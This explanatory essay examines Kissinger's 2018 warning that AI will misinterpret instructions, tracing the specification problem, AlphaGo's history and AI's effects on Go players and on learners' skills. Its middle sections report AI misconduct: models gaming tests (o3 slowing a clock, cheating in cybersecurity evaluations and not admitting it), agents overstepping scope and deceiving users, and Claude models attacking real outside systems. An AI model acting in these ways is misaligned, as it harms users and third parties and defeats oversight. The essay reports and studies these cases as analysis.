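# Kissinger's 2018 warning that AI will misinterpret human instructions

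## What did Kissinger write, and how did he come to write it?

In June 2018 the American magazine *The Atlantic* published *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay on artificial intelligence (AI) by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. Kissinger argued that human society was unprepared for AI, and he named three concerns: that AI may achieve unintended results, change human thought and values, and be unable to explain its conclusions. On the first, he wrote that "AI will misinterpret human instructions due to its inherent lack of context." Context here means the unstated facts, purposes and norms that a person relies on to understand an instruction.

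People sometimes quote that line with "may" in place of "will". The slip is easy to make because Kissinger used "may" two sentences earlier, where he wrote that AI "may achieve unintended results." Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who heard Kissinger discuss the essay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), softened the line differently. In his summary, he wrote that lack of context "can lead AI to misinterpret human instructions" and moved the point from the discussion of unintended results to that of changed human thought (Wladawsky-Berger, 2019).

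Kissinger's "will" is less definite in context. His sentence begins "More likely is the danger that", and he was comparing this danger with the science-fiction plot in which AI turns on its creators. He did not predict that every instruction would go wrong. "Inherent" is the stronger word, because it implies that the lack of context is part of what AI is and not a fault of the systems of 2018. Yet a few lines later he asked how far it is possible to enable AI "to comprehend the context that informs its instructions", which suggests he had not settled the question.

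Kissinger, born in Germany in 1923, served in the US Army in the Second World War and taught history and government at Harvard for two decades. He was then national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, received the Nobel Peace Prize, and went on advising political leaders until he died in November 2023, according to Hachette Book Group's *Henry A Kissinger*.

### The argument of the essay

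Kissinger used the history of printing to think about AI. He called the 15th-century printing press the technical advance that had most altered modern history until then, because it let the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and the Age of Reason gradually replace the Age of Religion. He thought today's world order, which grew out of the Age of Reason, was in upheaval, and that the upheaval might end in a world reliant on machines "ungoverned by ethical or philosophical norms."

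Kissinger next described the internet as a preview of AI. He wrote that people online retrieve information but seldom ask about its meaning or context. As search engines learn to predict their preferences and personalise the results, "Truth becomes relative." He argued that politics suffers too, because campaigns that can target very small groups break up any shared sense of priorities, and leaders pressured by all those groups lose the time to reflect.

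Kissinger distinguished AI from ordinary automation, which he said deals with means, while AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives." This is the shakiest claim in the essay. His main examples were game-playing programs, whose builders set the objective. Kissinger conceded this later in the essay, when he wrote that AI "knows only one purpose: to win." Such programs do find their own ways to win, and these can surprise their builders. Most of his argument depends only on this weaker claim.

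He also imagined a driverless car that must kill either a grandparent or a child. If the car could talk and someone asked it to explain its choice, he wrote, it would probably have to answer that it followed mathematical principles, not human ones, or that it had been trained to act but not to explain. He expected such cars to be common within a decade. He also expected "extraordinary benefits" from AI in medicine, clean energy and other fields.

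Kissinger then raised three concerns. His only example of a misread instruction was Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that produced racist abuse instead. His larger fear was that small deviations in an AI system left to itself could "cascade into catastrophic departures."

Kissinger's discussion of human thought and values drew mostly on the board game Go. He argued that people had played it both to win and to learn strategies they might use elsewhere in life, and that a program built only to win changes the game's purpose. He asked whether children should learn values by talking with "untethered algorithms". He also doubted that programmers could limit AI's mistakes by requiring "ethical" or "reasonable" outcomes, since whole academic disciplines exist because people cannot agree on what those words mean.

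Kissinger worried that AI may soon find better solutions than people do but be unable to explain them in a way people can follow. He wrote that every civilisation has had some way of explaining the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. For him, the most difficult and important question was what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed people's ability to explain the world.

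Kissinger ended the essay with a political appeal. He argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology spread, whereas the present age has "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy." Technologists, he wrote, were busy pushing the limits of their discoveries, philosophers lacked knowledge of how AI works, and governments were more likely to study its uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition. Other countries had made AI a major national project, but the United States had not. He therefore asked the US government to consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision, and warned that the effort had to start soon.

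### The talk he nearly missed

Kissinger wrote that his interest in AI began by chance three years earlier, at a conference on transatlantic issues. He was about to skip a session on AI when "the beginning of the presentation held me in my seat." The speaker described a computer program that would soon challenge international champions at Go.

That version mentions only the speaker, but later tellings include Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of Google at the time of the talk. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in December 2021, Kissinger said that he had been trying to avoid the talk, and that Schmidt "stood in the door of the room" and urged him to go back in. He told Newsweek much the same in an interview about the book he published that year: "I almost skipped the session, but he stopped me." The accounts fit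 together well enough, in that Schmidt got him back into the room and he stayed because of the talk.

The date is less certain. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview with the two men, places the lecture at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, an annual private conference of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. Fortune (2023) repeated the year, citing TIME. Kissinger seems to have given more than one date. He told Newsweek in 2021 that it was "five years ago", which points to 2016. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that he also said 2016 at an MIT event in February 2019. But Wladawsky-Berger, who attended the same event, wrote down 2015.

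June 2015 fits better, mainly because of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. The chess programs of the 1990s searched enormous numbers of positions and scored each one by rules that programmers had written by hand. Go allows far more moves at each turn, and nobody had managed to write good rules for judging a position. The speaker presumably meant this when he insisted, as Kissinger recalled, that skill at Go "could not be preprogrammed."

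DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, got around the difficulty with AlphaGo, a program that learned to judge positions. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5-0 in a private match, and DeepMind announced the result the following January. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4-1 in Seoul. Experts said the breakthrough had come a decade early, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3-0.

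Kissinger's description of the talk fits June 2015 better than June 2016. He heard about a program that "would soon challenge international champions", and he wrote that AlphaGo beat the greatest players "in the months following the speech". In June 2015, those matches were still to come. By June 2016, the match with Lee was three months old and famous, and a speaker on AlphaGo is unlikely to have left it out. Kissinger's words could conceivably refer to the later match with Ke, but they would be a strange way to describe a program that had already beaten Lee.

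The conference agendas also suggest 2015 rather than 2016. Kissinger remembered that AI "appeared on the agenda". Bilderberg met from 11 to 14 June 2015 in Telfs, Austria, and The Washington Times (2015) printed an agenda that listed artificial intelligence first. Bilderberg Meetings (2016) included "Technological innovation" among the topics for the next year's conference, in Dresden, but didn't mention AI by name. June 2015 is also three years before June 2018. This isn't proof, since a session on technological innovation could well have covered AI. But what Kissinger wrote in 2018 about the state of the program is better evidence than a round number he gave in an interview when he was 98.

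Kissinger did not name the speaker, and if the talk was at Bilderberg he was not free to. Participants may use what they hear there but may not reveal who said it, as DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015) explained at the time. The speaker was most likely Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, though this is an inference. Kissinger wrote of the speaker and "His machine", which suggests that the speaker had built the program. Hassabis is the only person from DeepMind on the list of participants in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015), which also includes Kissinger and Schmidt. All three also appear on the 2016 list in City A.M.'s *Bilderberg meets today*, so attendance doesn't establish the year of the talk. Schmidt has said that he introduced Kissinger to Hassabis, according to Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025),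 but not that Hassabis gave the talk.

### How the Go programs learned

Kissinger's summary of the talk contains a mistake that matters a little for his argument. In his account, the computer received Go's basic rules, played "innumerable games against itself", learned from its errors and so surpassed its human mentors. AlphaGo did improve by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play, but its training did not start that way.

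The AlphaGo that played Fan and Lee learned first from human games. DeepMind trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical weights, on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could often predict their moves. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, keeping the adjustments that led to wins. DeepMind used games from this self-play to train another network, which estimated who would win from any given position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead along the moves that the first network rated as promising and used the second to help judge the resulting positions. The version that beat Ke also learned first from human games.

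AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, was the first version to learn from the rules alone. It began with random moves. At each turn it searched ahead, which led to better moves than its neural network chose unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's results and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next round of searching stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. In December 2017, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go.

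So Kissinger's account of a talk in 2015 describes a program that arrived about two years later. The speaker may have simplified, but Kissinger more likely mixed up the programs in memory, because he did so elsewhere. At MIT, The Tech reported, he marvelled that AlphaGo had found a new "style of chess". He told TIME about a "Deep Think computer" that learned chess by playing itself for four hours, which must be AlphaZero.

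The error weakens the opening of the essay more than its conclusion. Kissinger was alarmed by machines that acquire knowledge "by processes particular to themselves", but the program that beat Lee had learned much of what it knew from human games. Near the end of the essay, though, he correctly described a later program, AlphaZero, as one that received only the rules and used no human games.

### From the talk to the essay

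Many people were surprised that Kissinger, at 95, had written about AI before it was a fashionable subject, but his biographer Niall Ferguson was not. In his foreword to *Genesis*, the posthumous book on AI by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2025 in its Czech edition), Ferguson noted that Kissinger first became widely known for a book on another new technology, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). In January 1968 Kissinger wrote a paper for the politician Nelson Rockefeller on how computers might help officials who were overwhelmed by information. After his first year as Nixon's national security adviser, he tried to get such a computer, but the CIA turned him down.

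His quarrel with Silicon Valley also predated the talk. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?*, he visited Google in 2008, worried that the company was a threat to civilisation. He told TIME that he had feared a single company that could supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible: "So the truth became relative." The essay's passage on the internet makes the same complaint in nearly the same words, so that part of his argument had nothing to do with Go.

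The talk gave Kissinger a reason to study AI itself. In the essay he wrote that, aware of his "lack of technical competence", he had organised informal dialogues with the help of acquaintances in technology and the humanities. He later gave Schmidt more of the credit, telling TIME that Schmidt "set up little seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks" and took part in them himself. Kissinger described these sessions as "just argumentative", with no book planned. According to Wladawsky-Berger's notes from MIT, the discussions ran for three years before the essay, and Kissinger grew increasingly worried that technical knowledge of AI was far ahead of any understanding of its political and human effects.

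Kissinger wanted "a number of little groups that ask questions" about AI, as he had seen small groups do about nuclear weapons. When those weapons were new, he told TIME, concerned professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on most Saturday afternoons to ask what could be done about them, and came up with the idea of arms control.

His own group eventually shrank to three. He and Schmidt brought in Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who became dean of MIT's new college of computing, to help them write up their ideas. During the pandemic the three met every Sunday, for up to four hours by Huttenlocher's account, which led to *The Age of AI*, published in 2021.

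## Is this the specification problem?

Kissinger's warning is mostly the specification problem in ordinary language. AI researchers use that term for the difficulty of stating a goal to a machine so that pursuing the stated goal brings about what people wanted. His sentence does not clearly cover a machine that knows what people want and does something else.

The problem is much older than Kissinger's essay. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) noted that checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He worried that machines would act too fast for people to see what was going wrong and stop it, and he compared them to the magic in old stories that grants wishes too literally. In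 W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. Wiener wrote that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they need to check beforehand that the goal they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's explanation of such failures is close to Kissinger's. He expected bad results when two parties "essentially foreign to each other" work together and their communication about the purpose is "incomplete". But Kissinger blamed a lack in the AI, whereas Wiener blamed the communication, which people can improve by saying more.

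The problem can be stated formally. Suppose a machine chooses an action *a* from some set. Let S(*a*) be how well the action scores on the objective that people stated, and W(*a*) how well its result matches what they wanted. The machine picks the action with the highest S, but that action may not have the highest W, and its W may even be very low.

Wiener's own example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the factory can make 1,000 bottles a day at a cost of £2 each, and customers will buy 400 a day at £3. The stated objective is to make as many bottles as possible, but the owner wants profit. Making 1,000 bottles costs £2,000 and brings in £1,200, a loss of £800 a day, while making 400 would earn a profit of £400. The mistake in the objective becomes noticeable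 only when the factory is powerful enough to make more bottles than customers will buy. If it could make only 300 a day, nobody would notice, because every extra bottle would add to the profit.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) adds the example of a household robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat. This is a clear case of missing context, since the robot doesn't know that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value.

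Quanta Magazine (2020) ran an article on Russell's work under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem." An AI that does what people ask can still misread them, as Kissinger feared, because anyone who takes Midas literally has misread him. Another Quanta article, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to work out what the user had intended by a faulty command and succeeded surprisingly often.

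If Russell's remedy can work, engineers can reduce the lack of context that Kissinger called "inherent". Russell told Conn that what people ask for is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth". He therefore wants machines that start out unsure of people's goals and learn about them by watching what people do. Such a robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his relatives too.

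### Ten failing tests

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make ten failing tests pass. (Tests are short programs that check whether other software works.) The agent might misunderstand the request and, if the project has two sets of tests, repair the wrong set. Or it might make the right ten pass by removing a feature that was causing the errors. Customers rely on that feature, but no test covers it and the programmer never thought to mention it. In the second case, the instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the programmer wants and expects the agent to understand.

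The agent might also know that the programmer wants working software, but still rewrite the tests so that they pass no matter what the software does. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated or measured goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A program with no notion of what people want can do this too, by finding a trick that happens to score well. But some recent models seem to do it knowingly. The writer Benjamin Todd describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program run faster, slowed the computer's clock a thousandfold so that the program only seemed faster. The model's written reasoning suggested that it knew this was cheating.

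Kissinger's "misinterpret human instructions" describes the agent that repairs the wrong tests, and his "lack of context" describes the one that removes the feature. Neither phrase fits the agent that rewrites the tests, which has the context and interprets the instruction correctly. His broader heading, that AI "may achieve unintended results", covers all three cases, but his explanation of why they happen covers only the first two.

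The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the programmer adds "keep every feature", the agent will probably stop removing features. Adding "don't change the tests" rules out only one trick, and an agent that prioritizes passing the tests over making the software work may find another. So one way to tell the failures apart is to supply the missing context and see whether the agent behaves differently.

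### Was Tay a case of misread instructions?

Kissinger's warning is only partly about the specification problem. He wrote that Tay, the chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016, could not define the "friendly" and "reasonable" language that its makers had asked for. But Microsoft blamed Tay's users. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and said "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours, BBC's *Tay* reported.

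Some users asked Tay to repeat abusive messages they had written, and it followed those instructions correctly. That can't explain all the offensive replies, though. The Hacker News called some of the others "organic", and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate such material itself. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in blaming attackers. It is unclear how much of the abuse users dictated and how much Tay generated.

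The replies that Tay composed fit Kissinger's argument better, though even there "misinterpret" seems the wrong word. Microsoft wanted a bot that would pick up the casual speech of young people. Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and Microsoft had apparently set no effective limit on what it should learn. That is a failure to specify what Microsoft wanted, so Tay does illustrate the specification problem, but it is not a very good example of a machine misinterpreting the word "friendly".

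Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would have been a better example for Kissinger, because its makers gave it instructions in plain English. Todd recounts that in July 2025 they told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to "follow the tone and context" of the user. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, which nobody at xAI had wanted. The company later said that one of the causes was the instruction about political incorrectness, which a human employee would have understood to have limits.

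### Who sets the goal?

Kissinger's warning about instructions fits poorly with his claim that AI sets its own objectives, because a machine that chose its own goals would not need to interpret anyone's instructions. In the specification problem, people supply the goal, as they did for AlphaGo, and any failure comes from the goal they supplied.

Russell (2022) took this view in *If We Succeed*. He quoted Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means" and described the standard way of building AI similarly, with people defining the objectives and the machine doing the rest. In his account, a catastrophe would require only a highly competent machine and people who can't state their preferences completely, and the harmful objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted".

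Kissinger soon endorsed the same position. In August 2019 he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published *The Metamorphosis* in The Atlantic, where they wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". They did not explain the change, and with three authors it is hard to know whose idea it was. They also addressed the difficulty Kissinger had seen in Tay. They suggested that AI might practise defining words such as "ethical" and "reasonable" in simulations, and that people could audit it and correct it when it got human values wrong.

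A better version of Kissinger's original claim starts from Todd's point that developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They can only reward behaviour that looks good to them, and the network may learn something else, such as flattering the people who rate its answers. It may also acquire intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. An AI could therefore end up with objectives that nobody meant to give it. But those objectives would still come from training that people designed, so this looks more like another specification failure than a machine setting its own goals.

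### "Target A" and King Midas

In 2021 Kissinger gave TIME a military version of his worry. If someone tells AI weapons that "Target A is what I want", he said, they "might decide that something else meets these criteria even better". This is closer to the researchers' version of the problem than his 2018 sentence was, because the weapon searches for the best match to a set of criteria and the commander didn't foresee what that match would be. Wiener had imagined a similar case, in which a machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points at the cost of national survival.

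The error in Kissinger's example is the opposite of the one in the Midas story, however. Whoever granted Midas's wish followed his words too closely, while Kissinger's weapon disregards the commander's words and acts on what it takes to be their purpose. Russell's approach carries some of the same risk, because a machine that treats people's requests only as evidence of what they want may guess wrong. His answer is that a machine uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because it can treat their reaching for the off switch as evidence that they dislike its plan. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason and may disable the switch.

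Kissinger returned to the subject of weapons during the war in Ukraine, warning of systems "capable of defining, assessing and targeting their own perceived threats", as New Oxford Review's *Peace, They Rarely Say* quotes him. He seems to have moved back towards the idea of machines that set their own objectives.

A promotional video for *Genesis* came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. In it, an AI clone of Kissinger's voice told the story of Midas and asked what it shows about humanity "trying to wield a power which they cannot possibly understand", Futurism reported. The Hill's *Kissinger on AI* said that the speaker was AI-generated but quoted the lines as Kissinger's. Neither outlet reported who wrote the lines, so they are weak evidence of what he thought. The video uses Midas to represent people who don't understand the power they hold, while Russell's point is that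 Midas asked for the wrong thing. Losey read the story as Russell does, as a warning "to be careful what you ask for".

The book is better evidence, and it goes further than the 2018 sentence. In a passage that The Washington Times (2024) quoted, Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that training an AI to understand people and then hoping it respects them is neither safe nor likely to succeed. On this view, a machine could have all the context it needs and still do something other than what people intended.

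Few writers on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, seem to have connected Kissinger's 2018 sentence with the specification problem. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, posted a link to Kissinger's essay on 1 June 2018 with a one-line description and no comment on the argument. The Genetic Literacy Project reproduced the sentence in a digest of the essay. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review of *The Age of AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, quoted a different line, about AI making mistakes faster than people do. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, a *Book review* of *Genesis* didn't mention the sentence and valued the book mainly because Kissinger's reputation might make political and military leaders take AI risks seriously. Alignment researchers already had Wiener's warning and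 the Midas story, and may have felt they didn't need another version.

### Is missing context what goes wrong now?

AI misbehaviour is sometimes a specification problem, but a good deal of the recent misbehaviour looks more like gaming. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity exercises that required finding a hidden "flag". It counted a shortcut as cheating if the rules banned it or it fell outside the scope of the task. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6-Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

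Where the rules banned a shortcut, the model had the relevant context and took the shortcut anyway. Other cases may have been honest misjudgements of scope. The models often failed to admit the cheating afterwards, and when a user challenged them they called it wrong less than half the time, CyberScoop reported. That doesn't settle the matter, since they may not have grasped the norm or may have been making excuses. The institute also found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected the training methods. This is more telling, because one would expect more capable models to cheat less if the main cause were misunderstanding the task.

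The research group METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on many sources and lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involve both deception and overreach (knowingly going beyond the agent's intended scope). An agent that hides what it has done presumably has some idea that the user would object. But METR chose these cases because the agents were acting against what users wanted, so the list can't show how often agents simply misunderstand.

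The most revealing evidence comes from accidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each exercise, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment had left the connection live. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

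On one reading, this is what Kissinger warned about. People gave the models false context and left out an important limit, and the models acted on what they were given. Anthropic leaned toward this reading in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. In a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It based this partly on an experiment much like the one the programmer could run with the ten tests. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and watched whether they acted differently.

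Whether this was a specification problem depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Missing context explains a good part of that failure, although the model hardly tried to check its assumption.

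Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, kept writing that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that it wasn't, it acknowledged more risk of real harm but carried on much as before. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but the task seems to have biased its interpretation. It did stop when the evidence became unambiguous, which suggests that the facts still had some influence on its behaviour.

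A third system, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack once it realised the mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

This account comes from Anthropic, which warns that its models' written reasoning may not reflect everything behind their actions and has asked METR to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, though adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. A fuller briefing might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but stopping Mythos 5 would probably have required something close to proof.

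## Has AI changed how people reason, as he feared?

Kissinger also worried that AI would change human thought and values, and that it would reach conclusions it could not explain. He said only that these things "may" happen, but each concern implies a testable claim. The first implies that people who work with AI will copy its answers or defer to them, and get worse at reasoning for themselves. The second implies that AI will reach right answers that nobody can explain.

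### Could people learn AlphaGo's moves?

Kissinger's main example was the game of Go. He wrote that AlphaGo had won with moves "that humans had not conceived", and asked whether such moves were beyond the human brain or whether people could learn them from their "new master".

Professional Go players have learned a good deal from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any person, to choose a move in each position, then compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the player's move. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move lost three percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

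Go players' scores hardly rose between 1950 and 2016, then climbed sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and players got programs of similar strength to study with. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier recorded game. Before AI, these novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, so most of the gap disappeared. These gains are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the 60 moves that the study covered in each game.

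Players seem to have picked up some of the judgement behind the machine's moves, since memorising its answers can't explain all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues set aside the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had improved too. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just strayed from KataGo's line.

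A comparison of moves before and after 2016 can't prove that AI caused the improvement, and players who learn to prefer the moves KataGo ranks highly will score well when KataGo is used to rate them. A separate study by Shin and other researchers, which *Computers and chess masters* summarises, offers some evidence on cause. It looked at Go players conscripted into the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

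Go players also began to play more alike, at least in the corners of the board, where games usually begin. Over centuries, players had worked out standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equal. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these sequences in *The dual edges of AI*, using professional games from 2003 to 2021 and counting the first eight moves in each corner as one pattern. Until February 2017, when the first strong AI program became publicly available, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that had been almost unknown became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7%.

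The best players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, and stronger players are better at working out the reasons. Another possible explanation is that stronger players spend more hours preparing. Players spent less time on these early moves and more on the later stages, where they could not prepare with a program and had to think for themselves.

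In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found a much smaller effect. He studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves on the whole board. The variety of these openings had been falling for decades and reached its lowest point in 2012, well before AlphaGo. It rose moderately when AI arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to normal.

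The two results are compatible because players still start the game in a range of ways but handle the corners much more alike. When Beheim calls the disruption short-lived, he means that openings stopped changing so quickly, which doesn't imply that players went back to their old ones.

Kissinger's complaint that AI had changed the purpose of Go is about values, so it is harder to measure. Lee, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, agrees with him. Towforce's *Article* (2026), a chess forum post, quotes Lee telling MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

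It is less clear how much players copy AI. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train by replicating AI moves, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. But in Shin and colleagues' data, which cover 71 years, mostly before KataGo existed, professionals matched KataGo about 40% of the time. The two figures may be based on different moves. Even so, a strong player will often find the best move without copying it.

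Kissinger wrote in 2018 that people had not yet learned to overcome AlphaGo's moves, but they have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a member of the research team learned to do it unaided, using a trick that another program had discovered. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that versions of the trick still worked against KataGo after its developer had trained it to resist them.

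In July 2026 Shin Jinseo beat KataGo 2–1 in a more conventional way, though with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who said Shin got through a very complicated corner fight in the second game because he had memorised the answers from KataGo beforehand. Morse also thought Shin was better at calculating ahead, while KataGo was far better at judging who was likely to win. Kissinger expected nearly the reverse. He had written that machines uniquely do "unprecedented memorization and computation", not thinking.

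### Less effort or less skill?

Go professionals may be an unusually favourable case. They study for a living and have to play their matches without help, whereas most people who use AI at work or school can let a program do the thinking for them.

People do seem to think less hard when they use AI. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers reported putting in less cognitive effort when they used generative AI. But the survey relied on self-reports, and making less effort during a task is not the same as losing skill. Someone who uses a calculator may still be able to do long division. To find out whether skill declines, researchers have to test people without AI after they have used it.

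*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned people to work through a set of problems with or without an AI assistant. The assistant, GPT-5, already had the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor answering wrongly cost them money.

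| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak students in the AI group could pass that test by asking the assistant. In the second experiment, they screened people beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

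People's results seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The researchers did not assign anyone to ask for hints, so the people who did may have been more motivated to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

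The adults had probably missed some practice, or had got used to quick answers and become less willing to work, rather than forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues favour both explanations. They tested people immediately, so the effect could have worn off by the next day. It could also build up over months of daily use, as the researchers fear.

The risk is greater for students, because they are still learning the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Liu and colleagues describe, found that help from GPT-4 during maths practice left high school students worse at solving problems without it. A version that guided students through the work did less harm.

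AI can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared maths hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors in an experiment with 274 people. People who got ChatGPT's hints showed learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% for people who got no help. The human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The harm in the other experiments therefore seems to come from getting answers without having to work for them, rather than from using AI as such.

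None of this shows that people lose skills they have already mastered. The closest thing to such evidence is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, counting only examinations done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

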